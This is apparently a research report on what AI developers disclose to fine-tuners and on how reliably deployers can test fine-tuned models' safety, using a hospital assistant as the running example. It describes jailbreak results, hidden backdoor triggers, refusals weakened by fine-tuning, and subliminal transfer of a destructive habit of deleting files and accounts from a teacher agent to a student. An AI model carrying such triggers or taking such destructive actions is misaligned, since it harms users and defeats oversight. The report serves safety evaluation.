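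Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. But it also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, which shows that disclosure is possible.

Companies published much more about their models' capabilities than about their risks when reporting evaluations. Twelve of the 13 published capability results, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI evaluated risks before releasing their models and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability scores help to sell a model, whereas reporting risks could expose its developer to lawsuits.

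Only IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk evaluation. For a fine-tuner, being able to repeat an evaluation is almost as important as knowing its result. If a developer reports that its model refused 98% of harmful requests but withholds the requests, a fine-tuner that measures a 90% refusal rate on different requests cannot tell whether the model changed or the test was harder.

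Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safety measures worked. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its capability tests. A model can score well on questions that were in its training data, so without that information a fine-tuner cannot be sure how much of a high score reflects real ability.

The scores for downstream use look better, mainly because companies received points for recommending protections and publishing guidance on responsible use. Such advice is helpful, but a fine-tuner cannot learn from it how the base model behaved in a test. Six companies, including DeepSeek and Meta, also published no system for numbering and retiring versions, which could make it harder for a firm to know whether a safety result applied to the version it had fine-tuned.

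Companies disclosed little about how customers used their models, and some did not know. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, reported lacking important information from deployers.

None of the 100 indicators covers whether a developer tested how well its model's safety behaviour survives fine-tuning. A developer could therefore get a perfect score without disclosing the result most directly relevant to a fine-tuner. Guo and colleagues found that the base model's safety score does not reliably predict that result.

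### A closed model and an open one

The index covers flagship models as of May 2025, and Anthropic, for example, has since moved from Claude 4 to Claude Fable 5.2. To see what developers disclose about current models, we can compare Anthropic's Fable series with Kimi K3, an open-weight series from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the weights of the latest version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face by 5 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

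Anthropic releases each recent model in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable, the one for general use, has extra safeguards that prevent some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card, these safeguards are classifiers added to the underlying model.

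*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. The details Moonshot left out about K3's pretraining therefore also matter to anyone who fine-tunes K3.1 Pro.

| Item | Anthropic's Claude Fable | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Main documents | A system card of more than 200 pages for Fable 5.1 | A short introduction in the K3 card, with links to a blog post and full report; a launch post for K3.1 Pro |
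| Size and architecture | Undisclosed for Fable 5 | 2.8 trillion parameters; the K3 card names the main design features |
| Pretraining data | Undisclosed for Fable 5 | Datasets and collection methods undisclosed in the K3 card |
| Capability tests | Many benchmark scores for Fable 5.2, generally with safeguards on | Scores for K3 in reasoning, coding, agentic and multimodal tasks |
| Safety tests | Risk ratings, cybersecurity evaluations and testing by the independent evaluator METR for version 5.1 | A launch-post section on K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits |
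| Safeguards | Classifiers around the model, as well as safety training | Less hacking data in K3.1 Pro's training |

Moonshot AI discloses more about its models' design, while Anthropic gives a fuller account of its safety tests. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* card names the mechanisms the model uses to process long inputs, and the *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page provides code for loading and running the newer version. Fine-tuners need such details to train the model. Anthropic did not disclose the parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

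Neither company gives a fine-tuner much help with pretraining data. NVIDIA, which also hosts Kimi K3, wrote its own card for the model and noted that Moonshot's did not specify the datasets or how the company had collected and labelled them. NVIDIA also marked several entries about testing data "Undisclosed". A host can pass on only what it knows, so NVIDIA's card did not fill the gap. The Claude Mythos Preview card has a section headed "Training data and process", but a heading, like a keyword, does not guarantee detail.

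Moonshot's safety disclosure for K3.1 Pro is narrower but unusually concrete. Maier describes most of the launch post as a list of benchmark gains, with one section on how the company measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights. A security firm considering fine-tuning the model on its own code would want to know this, since the fine-tuning might restore some of what Moonshot removed. The hospital's supplier would learn little from this disclosure about how the model responds to patients in distress.

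The two companies' safeguards also have different consequences for someone who modifies a model. Moonshot's change is in the weights, so anyone who downloads them gets it, although it may not survive further training. Anthropic's classifiers are separate from the model. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports most of Fable's scores with safeguards on, so those scores are not a baseline for the underlying model alone.

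Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the company addressed weaknesses in the models' responses on self-harm and child safety largely through the system prompt of its own app, claude.ai, rather than through training. A company that built a patient-messaging tool on one of these models with its own system prompt could therefore miss the fix unless it read the card closely and wrote similar instructions. Deployers can act on this kind of disclosure because it describes both the weakness and the remedy.

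But Anthropic's fuller card is of limited use to fine-tuners because customers cannot download Fable. The Claude model that Bedrock's documentation lists for fine-tuning, Claude 3 Haiku, is several generations older, so a 2026 system card's results may not apply to it.

### What downstream developers say they lack

Outside assessments show what is missing from the public record, but not whether the people building on these models need it. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners for about an hour each, then surveyed 86 others, about their safety concerns, how they addressed them and what stood in their way.

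Survey respondents agreed most strongly that poor documentation and a shortage of staff were challenges, with both averaging 4.26 on a five-point scale. Poor documentation meant incomplete or missing records of safety evaluations for models and datasets. The ranking means little by itself, since ten of the 11 challenges scored between 4.00 and 4.26. Only four of the 18 interviewees had raised documentation as a challenge. The survey shows that developers recognise the problem when asked about it, but not that it troubles them more than unclear policies or a lack of good benchmarks.

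About 96% of respondents considered it very or extremely important to check the content of the data used to train the original model, but Wan and colleagues found that most large developers publish too little for anyone to do so. Interviewees who tried to check the data looked at samples of datasets or at descriptions on Hugging Face, which they used as a rough guide to how the model might behave.

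One interviewee complained that the available benchmarks often did not match a project's tasks and fields. Disclosing more about existing tests would not solve this. Even if a developer published every prompt it used, a hospital might find nothing about chest pain or medication errors because the developer had never tested for them.

Some developers rely on trust instead. Eight of the 18 interviewees trusted the companies that supplied their models to follow good safety practice, and four relied on outside resources, such as popular models and datasets, for quality. The invented software company made the same assumption when it left safety to the developer. Chae and colleagues' audit gives little support for treating popularity as a sign of good documentation.

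Keeping clear documentation was among the least common safety practices for downstream developers in the survey, so a deployer that buys a fine-tuned model may know even less about it than the firm that made it. One interviewee described putting disclaimers in documentation as a way to avoid responsibility for safety failures. This single account may help explain why so many warnings are too general to use.

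The sample was small and not very representative. Gao and colleagues interviewed 13 of the 667 Hugging Face users they contacted, plus five people from their own network. The survey respondents came from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants, and almost half had only one or two years' experience with deep learning. The researchers also did not separate the answers of fine-tuners from those of developers who used models unchanged. Someone who only writes prompts may have less need for details of the original training.

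Gao and colleagues also classified 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI. They linked four to the content of a model's pretraining data, 66 to fine-tuning data, and 440 to unreliable models. These counts don't measure how much harm better disclosure would prevent. As the researchers note, the database reflects what users can see, and a user who receives bad advice will rarely know what was in the training data or missing from the model card.

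### What large customers may learn in private

Developers may tell important customers more than they tell the public, but little is known about what they share. The best evidence is indirect. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses disclosed far more in public than those with large consumer markets, and IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs had the three highest scores. One possible reason is that business customers take on some of a model's risks and want assurances about its data and tests before they buy. If so, customers with enough bargaining power can obtain more information.

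Amazon is an exception, since it also sells its models mainly to businesses but scored only 39. Another company declined to take part in the index and told the researchers that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for firms focused on business customers. It may answer such questions under confidentiality agreements, or not at all.

Special access is slightly better documented than private information. Wan and colleagues report that developers regularly give customers and trusted outsiders access to their systems, but that only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they offered special access and roughly how many people had it. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work but published its system card. It is unclear whether those partners also received test results that were not in the card.

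The EU AI Act requires developers of many general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models, but developers do not have to publish all of it. A customer in Europe may therefore have information that neither the audit nor the index could detect.

A firm that downloads an open-weight model for free is less able than a large customer to get information from the developer. A hospital's software supplier that does this, for example, has no sales contract through which to demand unpublished test results. Unless the law entitles it to more, it has only the model card and whatever else the developer chose to publish.

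## Which missing facts would change what a deployer tests?

A missing fact about a model matters for testing a fine-tuned version if knowing it would lead the deployer to add, drop or change a test. A developer could publish a great deal about the model without including any facts of this kind.

### The version and its safeguards

A test result applies to one set of weights, and developers sometimes replace the weights without changing the model's name. Google released MedGemma 4B, an open-weight medical model, on 20 May 2025 and corrected it on 9 July. According to Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*, the original release lacked a token that marks the end of an image, which slightly degraded its performance on text and images together but not on text alone. A hospital that used the model to describe X-rays would need to repeat its tests on the corrected version, while one that used it to draft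 messages would not. Without the release note, both hospitals would have to retest everything, or would retest nothing because they didn't know the model had changed.

Deployers also need to know whether the safeguards are in the weights or in separate software. DeepSeek runs its open-weight reasoning model, R1, behind a filter on its own service. The filter compares each user's message with a list of keywords and sends any flagged conversation to another model, which checks the answer against 11 safety standards. The service withdraws answers that fail. People who download R1 don't get this filter. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports safety results with and without it, including for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's safety training.

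| Test of R1 | With the filter | Weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench safety score (higher is safer) | 89.3% | 35.0% |
| Unsafe answers to DeepSeek's own 1,120 questions | 8.5% | 25.2% |
| Refusals of the same questions | 27.3% | 5.6% |
| Unsafe answers when a jailbreak accompanied the question | 4.3% | 85.9% |

The HarmBench gap probably overstates the danger to patients, because R1 did especially badly on copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. The score also depended on which text DeepSeek judged, and the weights alone scored 58.0% when the model's written reasoning was hidden. The jailbreak result is harder to dismiss.

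A fine-tuner that had seen only the filtered figures might blame its own training data for a weakness that was already in the original weights. If it also had the unfiltered figures, it would test the fine-tuned weights alone against them, then add a filter, as DeepSeek advises, and test the two together. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) similarly states that some deployers of the company's open-weight models will need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products. Google ran its MedGemma safety tests without filters, which is the comparison a fine-tuner needs, but it reported only "minimal policy violations", without a rate.

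### What the model can do if it stops refusing

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) argues that developers should publish two kinds of result. A pre-mitigation evaluation measures the dangerous capabilities of a version of the model that refuses nothing. A post-mitigation evaluation measures how often the protected version helps with dangerous requests. DeepSeek R1's downloadable weights fall between these two versions because they have safety training but no filter. Fine-tuning can weaken that training, so a pre-mitigation result gives a fine-tuner a rough idea of how much harm the model could do if its refusals failed.

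Bowen and colleagues illustrated the argument with four models. They had no access to unprotected versions, so they estimated the models' dangerous knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept 39 that a classifier labelled unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on the knowledge questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half the dangerous requests and o1 with 10–15%. A fine-tuner that saw only o1's refusals would not know how much the model could reveal without them.

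If the unprotected model has dangerous knowledge, a fine-tuner should test refusals thoroughly after every round of training, including with jailbreaks. If it doesn't, a short check may be enough, and the fine-tuner can spend its time on harms in its own field. OpenAI provided this kind of evidence for gpt-oss-120b. It deliberately fine-tuned the model for harm using its own training tools, and the model still did not reach OpenAI's threshold for high capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

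Bowen and colleagues treat such results as lower bounds, because a better prompt might bring out more capability. A company that fine-tunes on chemistry data would have to measure again. The results are also of little help with everyday medical harm, because a model needs no rare capability to tell a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday.

### Languages, topics and leaked questions

Because the effect of fine-tuning on refusals varies by language, a deployer needs to know which languages the developer tested. Google says its safety prompts for MedGemma were mainly in English, so a hospital with many Spanish-speaking patients should treat Spanish as untested and test it on both the original and fine-tuned models. DeepSeek translated its safety questions into 50 languages. R1 earned 74.2% of the available points without the filter and 85.9% with it, and scored at least 60% in every language.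 A deployer could use the results for each language to decide which of its users' languages to test most, but they are only indirect evidence of what the safety training covered. DeepSeek's scoring also gave a refusal four points out of five, which would be a high score for a model that refused to answer a suicidal patient.

A filter can also hide which topics a model handles badly. DeepSeek concluded that R1 handled illegal activity very well and was only average on discrimination and on harmful behaviour, a category that includes self-harm and privacy violations. That matches the results with the filter on, when 6.6% of answers about illegal activity were unsafe, compared with 9.1% for discrimination and 13.0% for harmful behaviour. With the weights alone, the unsafe share for illegal activity was 28.9%, above discrimination at 19.7% and close to harmful behaviour at 32.5%. A company that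 downloaded R1 and relied on the written conclusion would give too little attention to illegal activity.

A good score means less if the test questions were in the training data. Google warns that MedGemma's pretraining data may have included related medical material and advises developers to validate the model on data that are not public. Its card also lists two datasets, MIMIC-CXR and SLAKE, as both training data and benchmarks. Google presumably trained and tested on separate parts of each, as is normal, but the test material is still much like the training material. The effect could be large. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that one safety filter scored 91.0% on public prompts and 33.8% on 145 new ones, though the purpose of the new prompts was also better disguised. A deployer that knew the test questions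 had leaked would write its own and give the public benchmark little weight.

### Known failures

A developer that discloses a specific weakness can save a deployer weeks of searching for it. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to prioritise the product operator's instructions over the user's, but reported that they did this less reliably than its closed model o4-mini. After reading this, a company supplying a hospital with an assistant built on gpt-oss would test whether users can make it ignore the hospital's instructions by telling it to. Google discloses that it has neither evaluated nor optimised MedGemma for multi-turn conversations, and that the model may be more sensitive to prompt wording than Gemma 3, on which it is based. A MedGemma deployer should therefore test whole conversations and ask each question in several ways.

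### Which other models supplied the training data

Distillation means training one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. Anyone who builds on one of these students has good reason to try the jailbreaks that worked on R1. The connection is easy to see because DeepSeek put "R1-Distill" in the students' names.

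When a developer doesn't name the teacher, a fine-tuner might hope to find inherited faults by reading the training data. Research on subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that look unrelated to it, shows why that can fail. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the usual experiment:

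1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and ask it to continue short sequences of numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences without the instruction about owls. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal in many different ways, and it often names the owl.

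In one experiment, Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student trained with the smallest possible LoRA adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% after full fine-tuning on the same data.

It matters whether the teacher and student started from the same base model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues proved that, when they did, one sufficiently small training step on any output from the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. A simplified version shows why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the base model's by a small change *d*. Its outputs then differ by about J*d*, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each weight. A student that starts from the base and takes one step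 to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's moves by ηJᵀJ*d*, where η sets the step size. The overlap between that movement and *d* is η‖J*d*‖², which can't be negative, whatever the data are about. If the student started from different weights, *d* would no longer be the difference between the two models, and the argument would fail.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a noticeable effect after thousands of larger steps, and in practice the effect can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model. At one adapter size, 50.4% of the trained model's answers mentioned wolves with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% did without it, compared with 8.9% before training. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. Feng and colleagues dispute the conclusion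 in the paper's title because other ways of limiting how far training changes a model also strengthened the effect, as did adding data. Many fine-tuners use LoRA, so even an effect that depended on it would concern them.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) found in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* that a dangerous habit can spread in a similar way to a harmless preference for wolves. They trained a Llama model to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for safe tasks, such as producing reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 word patterns related to deletion. A student model trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The figure was 6.9% for a control student whose teacher had learned reversible actions from the same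 tasks in the same format.

The results ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs. A second model checked 1,200 plans for any hint of deletion and removed one, but the habit persisted. Dang and colleagues suggest that the filtering itself may have carried the signal, since it discarded 39% to 84% of the teacher's plans and so changed which tasks the student saw. They also found a smaller average effect when a Llama teacher trained a Qwen student, and Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. Using a different base model therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

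Training on another model's answers can also weaken a model's refusals. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), researchers weakened the refusals of Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 teacher models. Student models trained only on the teachers' harmless answers inherited part of the weakness.

A fine-tuner that knows the teacher can test the student for the teacher's known faults, especially in ambiguous situations where the student has to choose. It should also ask how the teacher was made, since *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) concludes that a teacher's visible preferences don't fully account for what it passes on. To look for an unknown trait, Egan and colleagues fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and look for the weight change that is most consistent across them. The method recovered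 animal preferences without anyone specifying what to look for, but it requires several datasets known to come from the same teacher, so the fine-tuner still needs to know where the data came from.

### The hospital's tests, with and without the facts

Suppose the model card for the software company's base model gives benchmark scores, a licence and a warning that the model may generate harmful content. This time the company decides to test for safety. It chooses three tests:

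- accuracy on patient messages it kept out of training;
- HarmBench, in English, because it is widely used;
- MedSafetyBench, a public set of harmful medical requests described in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025).

These are sensible choices, but the company can't tell whether a refusal rate of 80% is a decline, and it tests safety only with single messages in English. Suppose the developer had published the facts in the table, which are invented for this example.

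| What the developer discloses | What the company does |
|---|---|
| It tested version 1.2; the company had downloaded 1.1. | Fine-tunes version 1.2 instead, so that the published results apply to its starting point. |
| The model refused 97% of a published set of harmful requests with a filter and 84% without. | Runs the same requests on the fine-tuned weights alone and compares the result with 84%, then tests again with its own filter. |
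| A version that refused nothing knew little about weapons. | Makes only a short check on weapons. |
| Safety training covered English and Chinese. | Tests messages about suicide, overdose and chest pain in Spanish, which many of the hospital's patients speak. |
| The MedSafetyBench questions were in the training data. | Replaces them with new questions written by nurses. |
| A model with the same base, known to reassure people too readily, wrote some of the training answers. | Tests vague symptoms for which reassurance would be dangerous. |
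| The model often dropped its warnings in long conversations. | Tests conversations of 20 messages. |

The company keeps its accuracy test, drops one benchmark and shortens another, so the second plan need not cost much more than the first. The second plan is also far more likely to catch the failures that would hurt a patient. The company still needs to test even when it has the facts, because the developer can't know how fine-tuning on 5,000 patient messages changed the model.

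### Why developers withhold these facts

Developers have four main reasons to withhold such facts: trade secrets, security, copyright claims and liability. The table rates how far each reason plausibly applies to each fact, based on what the fact would reveal.

| Fact | Trade secrets | Security | Copyright claims | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | None | None | None | Weak |
| Where the safeguards are | Weak | Moderate | None | Weak |
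| Results with and without safeguards | Weak | Strong for details, weak for a summary | None | Moderate |
| Languages and topics of safety training | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |
| Leaked test questions | Weak | None | Moderate | Weak |
| Models that supplied data | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| Known failures | Weak | Strong until fixed | Weak | Strong |

Trade secrecy is the most convincing reason to withhold the training recipe, because a competitor could copy it. Developers can disclose a version number without helping competitors. Naming the teacher model is a harder case, since it may reveal a valuable method or show that the developer broke another company's terms of use.

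Security can justify withholding a working jailbreak or the exact method behind a dangerous result. But a hospital's supplier needs much less detail than an attacker, and knowing that a model is weak in long conversations is enough to choose a test. Bowen and colleagues accept some secrecy for security reasons but argue that developers should at least state whether a model crossed a danger threshold and give the details to a government body in confidence. DeepSeek published the full instructions for the model that reviews R1's answers, so at least one developer thought it could safely describe its filter.

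Developers also have a good reason not to publish every test question, since later models may train on them. Google withholds some of its questions even from the team that builds the model. Developers could still publish the refusal rate, which doesn't carry this risk.

Copyright is a concern for anyone listing data sources. Chae and colleagues point out that people with rights over training data may bring claims even when a developer has released the weights under a permissive licence. But a developer can name the languages in its safety training, or the benchmarks that leaked into its training data, without listing the books and websites it used.

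Liability applies most directly to known failures. If a developer publishes one, an injured patient could use the admission to show that the developer knew of the danger, though it could also help the developer show that it had warned its customers.

Chae and colleagues consider the more general objection that compulsory disclosure costs a lot and can bury useful information. They reply that readers of model cards are more technically capable than ordinary consumers, but they also recommend a short list of required items. The seven facts in the table would fit on a page or two.

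### What developers cannot see

Developers also lack information about deployers. Chae and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to monitor what others build or to detect problems. When a separate cloud company hosts a model, its privacy promises can leave the developer just as uninformed.

Public documentation fills little of this gap. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) collected 1,253 fine-tunes and adapters of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, used a keyword filter to select the 521 with usable model cards, and had a language model check what each card covered. Only 148 cards documented the training dataset, and only 60 mentioned any safety aim or measure. Meta could read all 521 cards and still not know what data most of the models were trained on or whether anyone had tested them.

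As a result, a developer may keep testing for the dangers it can imagine. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be harmful to simulate an attacker, but the hospital's supplier may weaken the model by accident. If ten medical companies each found that the same base model handled suicidal patients badly after fine-tuning, the developer might hear from none of them, and the next company would get the same model card with no warning about the problem.

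## Can a deployer make up for missing information by testing the model itself?

A deployer might argue that it doesn't need a model's history if it can measure the model's behaviour. Patients will use the fine-tuned model, so a test of that model is more relevant than anything the developer published about an earlier version. A company that has downloaded the weights can also run the same test on the original model to get its own baseline.

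A deployer's own tests work well for common failures on the task it has in mind, but they often miss rare failures and those nobody thinks to look for. Even common failures are harder to count than they seem.

### Small changes in set-up change the score

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues measured how much safety scores vary for reasons a firm might consider trivial. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on the harmless Alpaca and Dolly datasets. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which control random parts of training such as the order of the examples, and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. With some additional runs in which Llama learned from its own answers, they had 150 models to test on SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests.

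Both models became less safe on both datasets, but the size of the change was unclear. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on four passes through Dolly complied with 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Part of that spread came from randomness in how the models generated their answers, as in most chatbots.

Researchers can average results over several random seeds, but a company deploys only one model, so it has to test the exact model it will release. If it retrains, it has to test again, even if the data and settings are the same.

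A deployer also has to ask each question more than once. Given the same request for abuse of Asian students twice, one of Fraser and colleagues' Llama models responded once with a rebuke and once with racist abuse. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, for Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority verdict from 20 answers on 92.5% of prompts. Using three answers per prompt raised agreement to 95%.

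The choice of benchmark can reverse the conclusion about whether fine-tuning made a model more or less safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems. The fine-tuned model gave fewer harmful answers than the original on SORRY-Bench but more on 500 harmful prompts from BeaverTails. In the experiments for *SafeTune*, seven benchmarks also disagreed enough to reverse the verdict on a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B.

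Counting refusals can also hide how bad the remaining answers are. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's online interface, the model complied with fewer harmful requests on average than before, probably because OpenAI had built safeguards into the service. But some of its answers to requests for hate speech contained threats and sexual insults that the original model had not produced.

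### Automated judges can misread a fine-tuned model

A company with hundreds of answers to assess will probably use an automated judge, as most researchers do. Fine-tuning a model can make the judge less accurate because it changes how the model writes.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained several models on ARC, a set of school science questions with one-letter answers. Some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. It flagged 48.7% of answers from the version of Qwen3-4B that did best on ARC, compared with 27.0% for the original. A company that saw only those figures might think its training had made the model dangerous, when it had mostly made it incoherent. The researchers recommend measuring coherence alongside safety, for example with perplexity, which is higher when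 text is harder for another language model to predict. Reading 20 of the answers would also reveal the problem.

A judge can also exaggerate a real decline in safety. For *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. A classifier then flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers to harmful prompts, up from 5.2%. Three Korean speakers from outside the team, who didn't know which model had written which answer, also found a rise, but only about 40% to 75% as large. One of the researchers had read smaller samples and found no rise. The share of answers to harmless Korean questions that the classifier flagged also rose, by 5.5 percentage points, which suggests that part of the apparent decline was a change in style.

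The judge's accuracy depends on the language. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham labelled 120 answers by hand, and their classifier matched their labels at least 80% of the time in English, Chinese and Korean, but not in Swahili. Three other judges fell below 80% in Korean. The researchers advise firms to test every language they serve, include harmless prompts as a check on the judge, and have a native speaker read a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them.

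Other research suggests that these problems are widespread. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that current judges give unstable measurements. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's answers became less accurate on another's. A company therefore can't assume that a judge that worked on the base model will work on its fine-tuned version.

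Better instructions may not solve this. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 LLM judges with different definitions of safety and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when a definition conflicted with their existing tendencies. A hospital could tell a judge that refusing to answer a suicidal patient is unsafe, and the judge might still score the refusal as safe.

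### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the original model gives harmful answers to 2% of test prompts, and the company wants to know whether fine-tuning has raised the rate to 5%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If each model gets its own random sample of prompts, the number needed per model is roughly

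n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that match the chosen risks. With rates of 0.02 and 0.05, n is 7.84 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585. A slightly more exact formula gives 588, so the company should plan for about 590 prompts per model, more than SORRY-Bench contains. To detect a rise from 2% to 3%, it would need about 3,800 prompts per model.

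The company can use fewer prompts if it gives the original and fine-tuned models the same ones and counts only those on which their results differ. In the best case, where the fine-tuned model fails every prompt that the original failed and some others, about 260 prompts would be enough. But the company would need either the original model or a record of which prompts that model failed, not just the developer's published percentage.

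Similar prompts add less information than different ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to get the effective number. Here m is the number of similar prompts in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If the company wrote 59 patient messages and had a language model produce ten versions of each, even a correlation of 0.1 would make its 590 prompts equivalent to about 310 independent ones.

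Even leading developers' public test sets can be too small to show that one model is better than another. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) re-examined the evidence that OpenAI's o1 was better than existing models at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The two public test sets, with 313 and 250 prompts, were too small to support this conclusion. It held only because the original researchers had also used larger internal datasets, which a small company is unlikely to have.

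### Why rare failures escape

A model can pass every prompt in a test and still fail on others. If a model fails a proportion p of prompts, the chance that it passes n independent prompts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 prompts, that chance is about 5%. A perfect score on 300 prompts therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%. The last column of the table uses Kaur's figures.

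| True failure rate | Chance that 300 prompts reveal no failure | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | about 30,000 |

Suppose 50 patients a day write to the hospital about chest pain, and the assistant wrongly tells 1 in 200 of them to wait. A test of 300 such messages would have a 22% chance of missing the fault. Once deployed, the assistant would give this dangerous advice about 90 times a year.

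The more severe the harm, the more certain a company should be before release. Kaur considers a regulator for whom approving an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If an unsafe model fails 1% of the time and a safe one half as often, the regulator needs 915 prompts without a failure to approve the model. If an unsafe model fails 0.1% of the time, and a safe one again half as often, the regulator needs more than 9,000. According to Kaur, a benchmark of ordinary size can still give strong evidence about failures that occur 1% of the time or more.

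All these calculations assume that the test prompts resemble what users will write. Kaur compared HarmBench and another benchmark, AdvBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were much more like each other than like the real messages. A perfect score on HarmBench therefore doesn't set an upper limit on how often a model will fail when patients use it. The company has an advantage over the developer because it can base its test on messages patients have sent.

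### What testing can settle without the developer

A company can learn a great deal about the intended task by itself. It can collect realistic messages, ask nurses which replies are safe and compare the fine-tuned model with the original. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* made this kind of comparison and found that a medical fine-tune did worse than its base on every safety measure.

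Hidden triggers are much harder to find. A trigger is a word or pattern that makes a model behave in a way it otherwise wouldn't, for instance because someone planted the association in its training data. A company that doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it in a prompt, and writing more prompts of the same kind hardly improves the odds. The model could pass every test and still fail almost every time the trigger appears. A list of training data sources wouldn't identify the trigger, but it might give the company a reason to choose a different model.

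Languages are easier to test if the company knows which ones its users will write in. Hawkins and colleagues' results in Portuguese showed that an English test can reveal little about another language. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham also tested their fine-tuned model in languages that weren't in its fine-tuning data. The share of answers flagged by a classifier rose by 11.7 percentage points in Thai, 9.4 in Javanese and 8.1 in Vietnamese, though nobody had checked the classifier's accuracy in those languages. A hospital can hire a Vietnamese speaker to read the answers, but it can't do this for every language a patient might write in.

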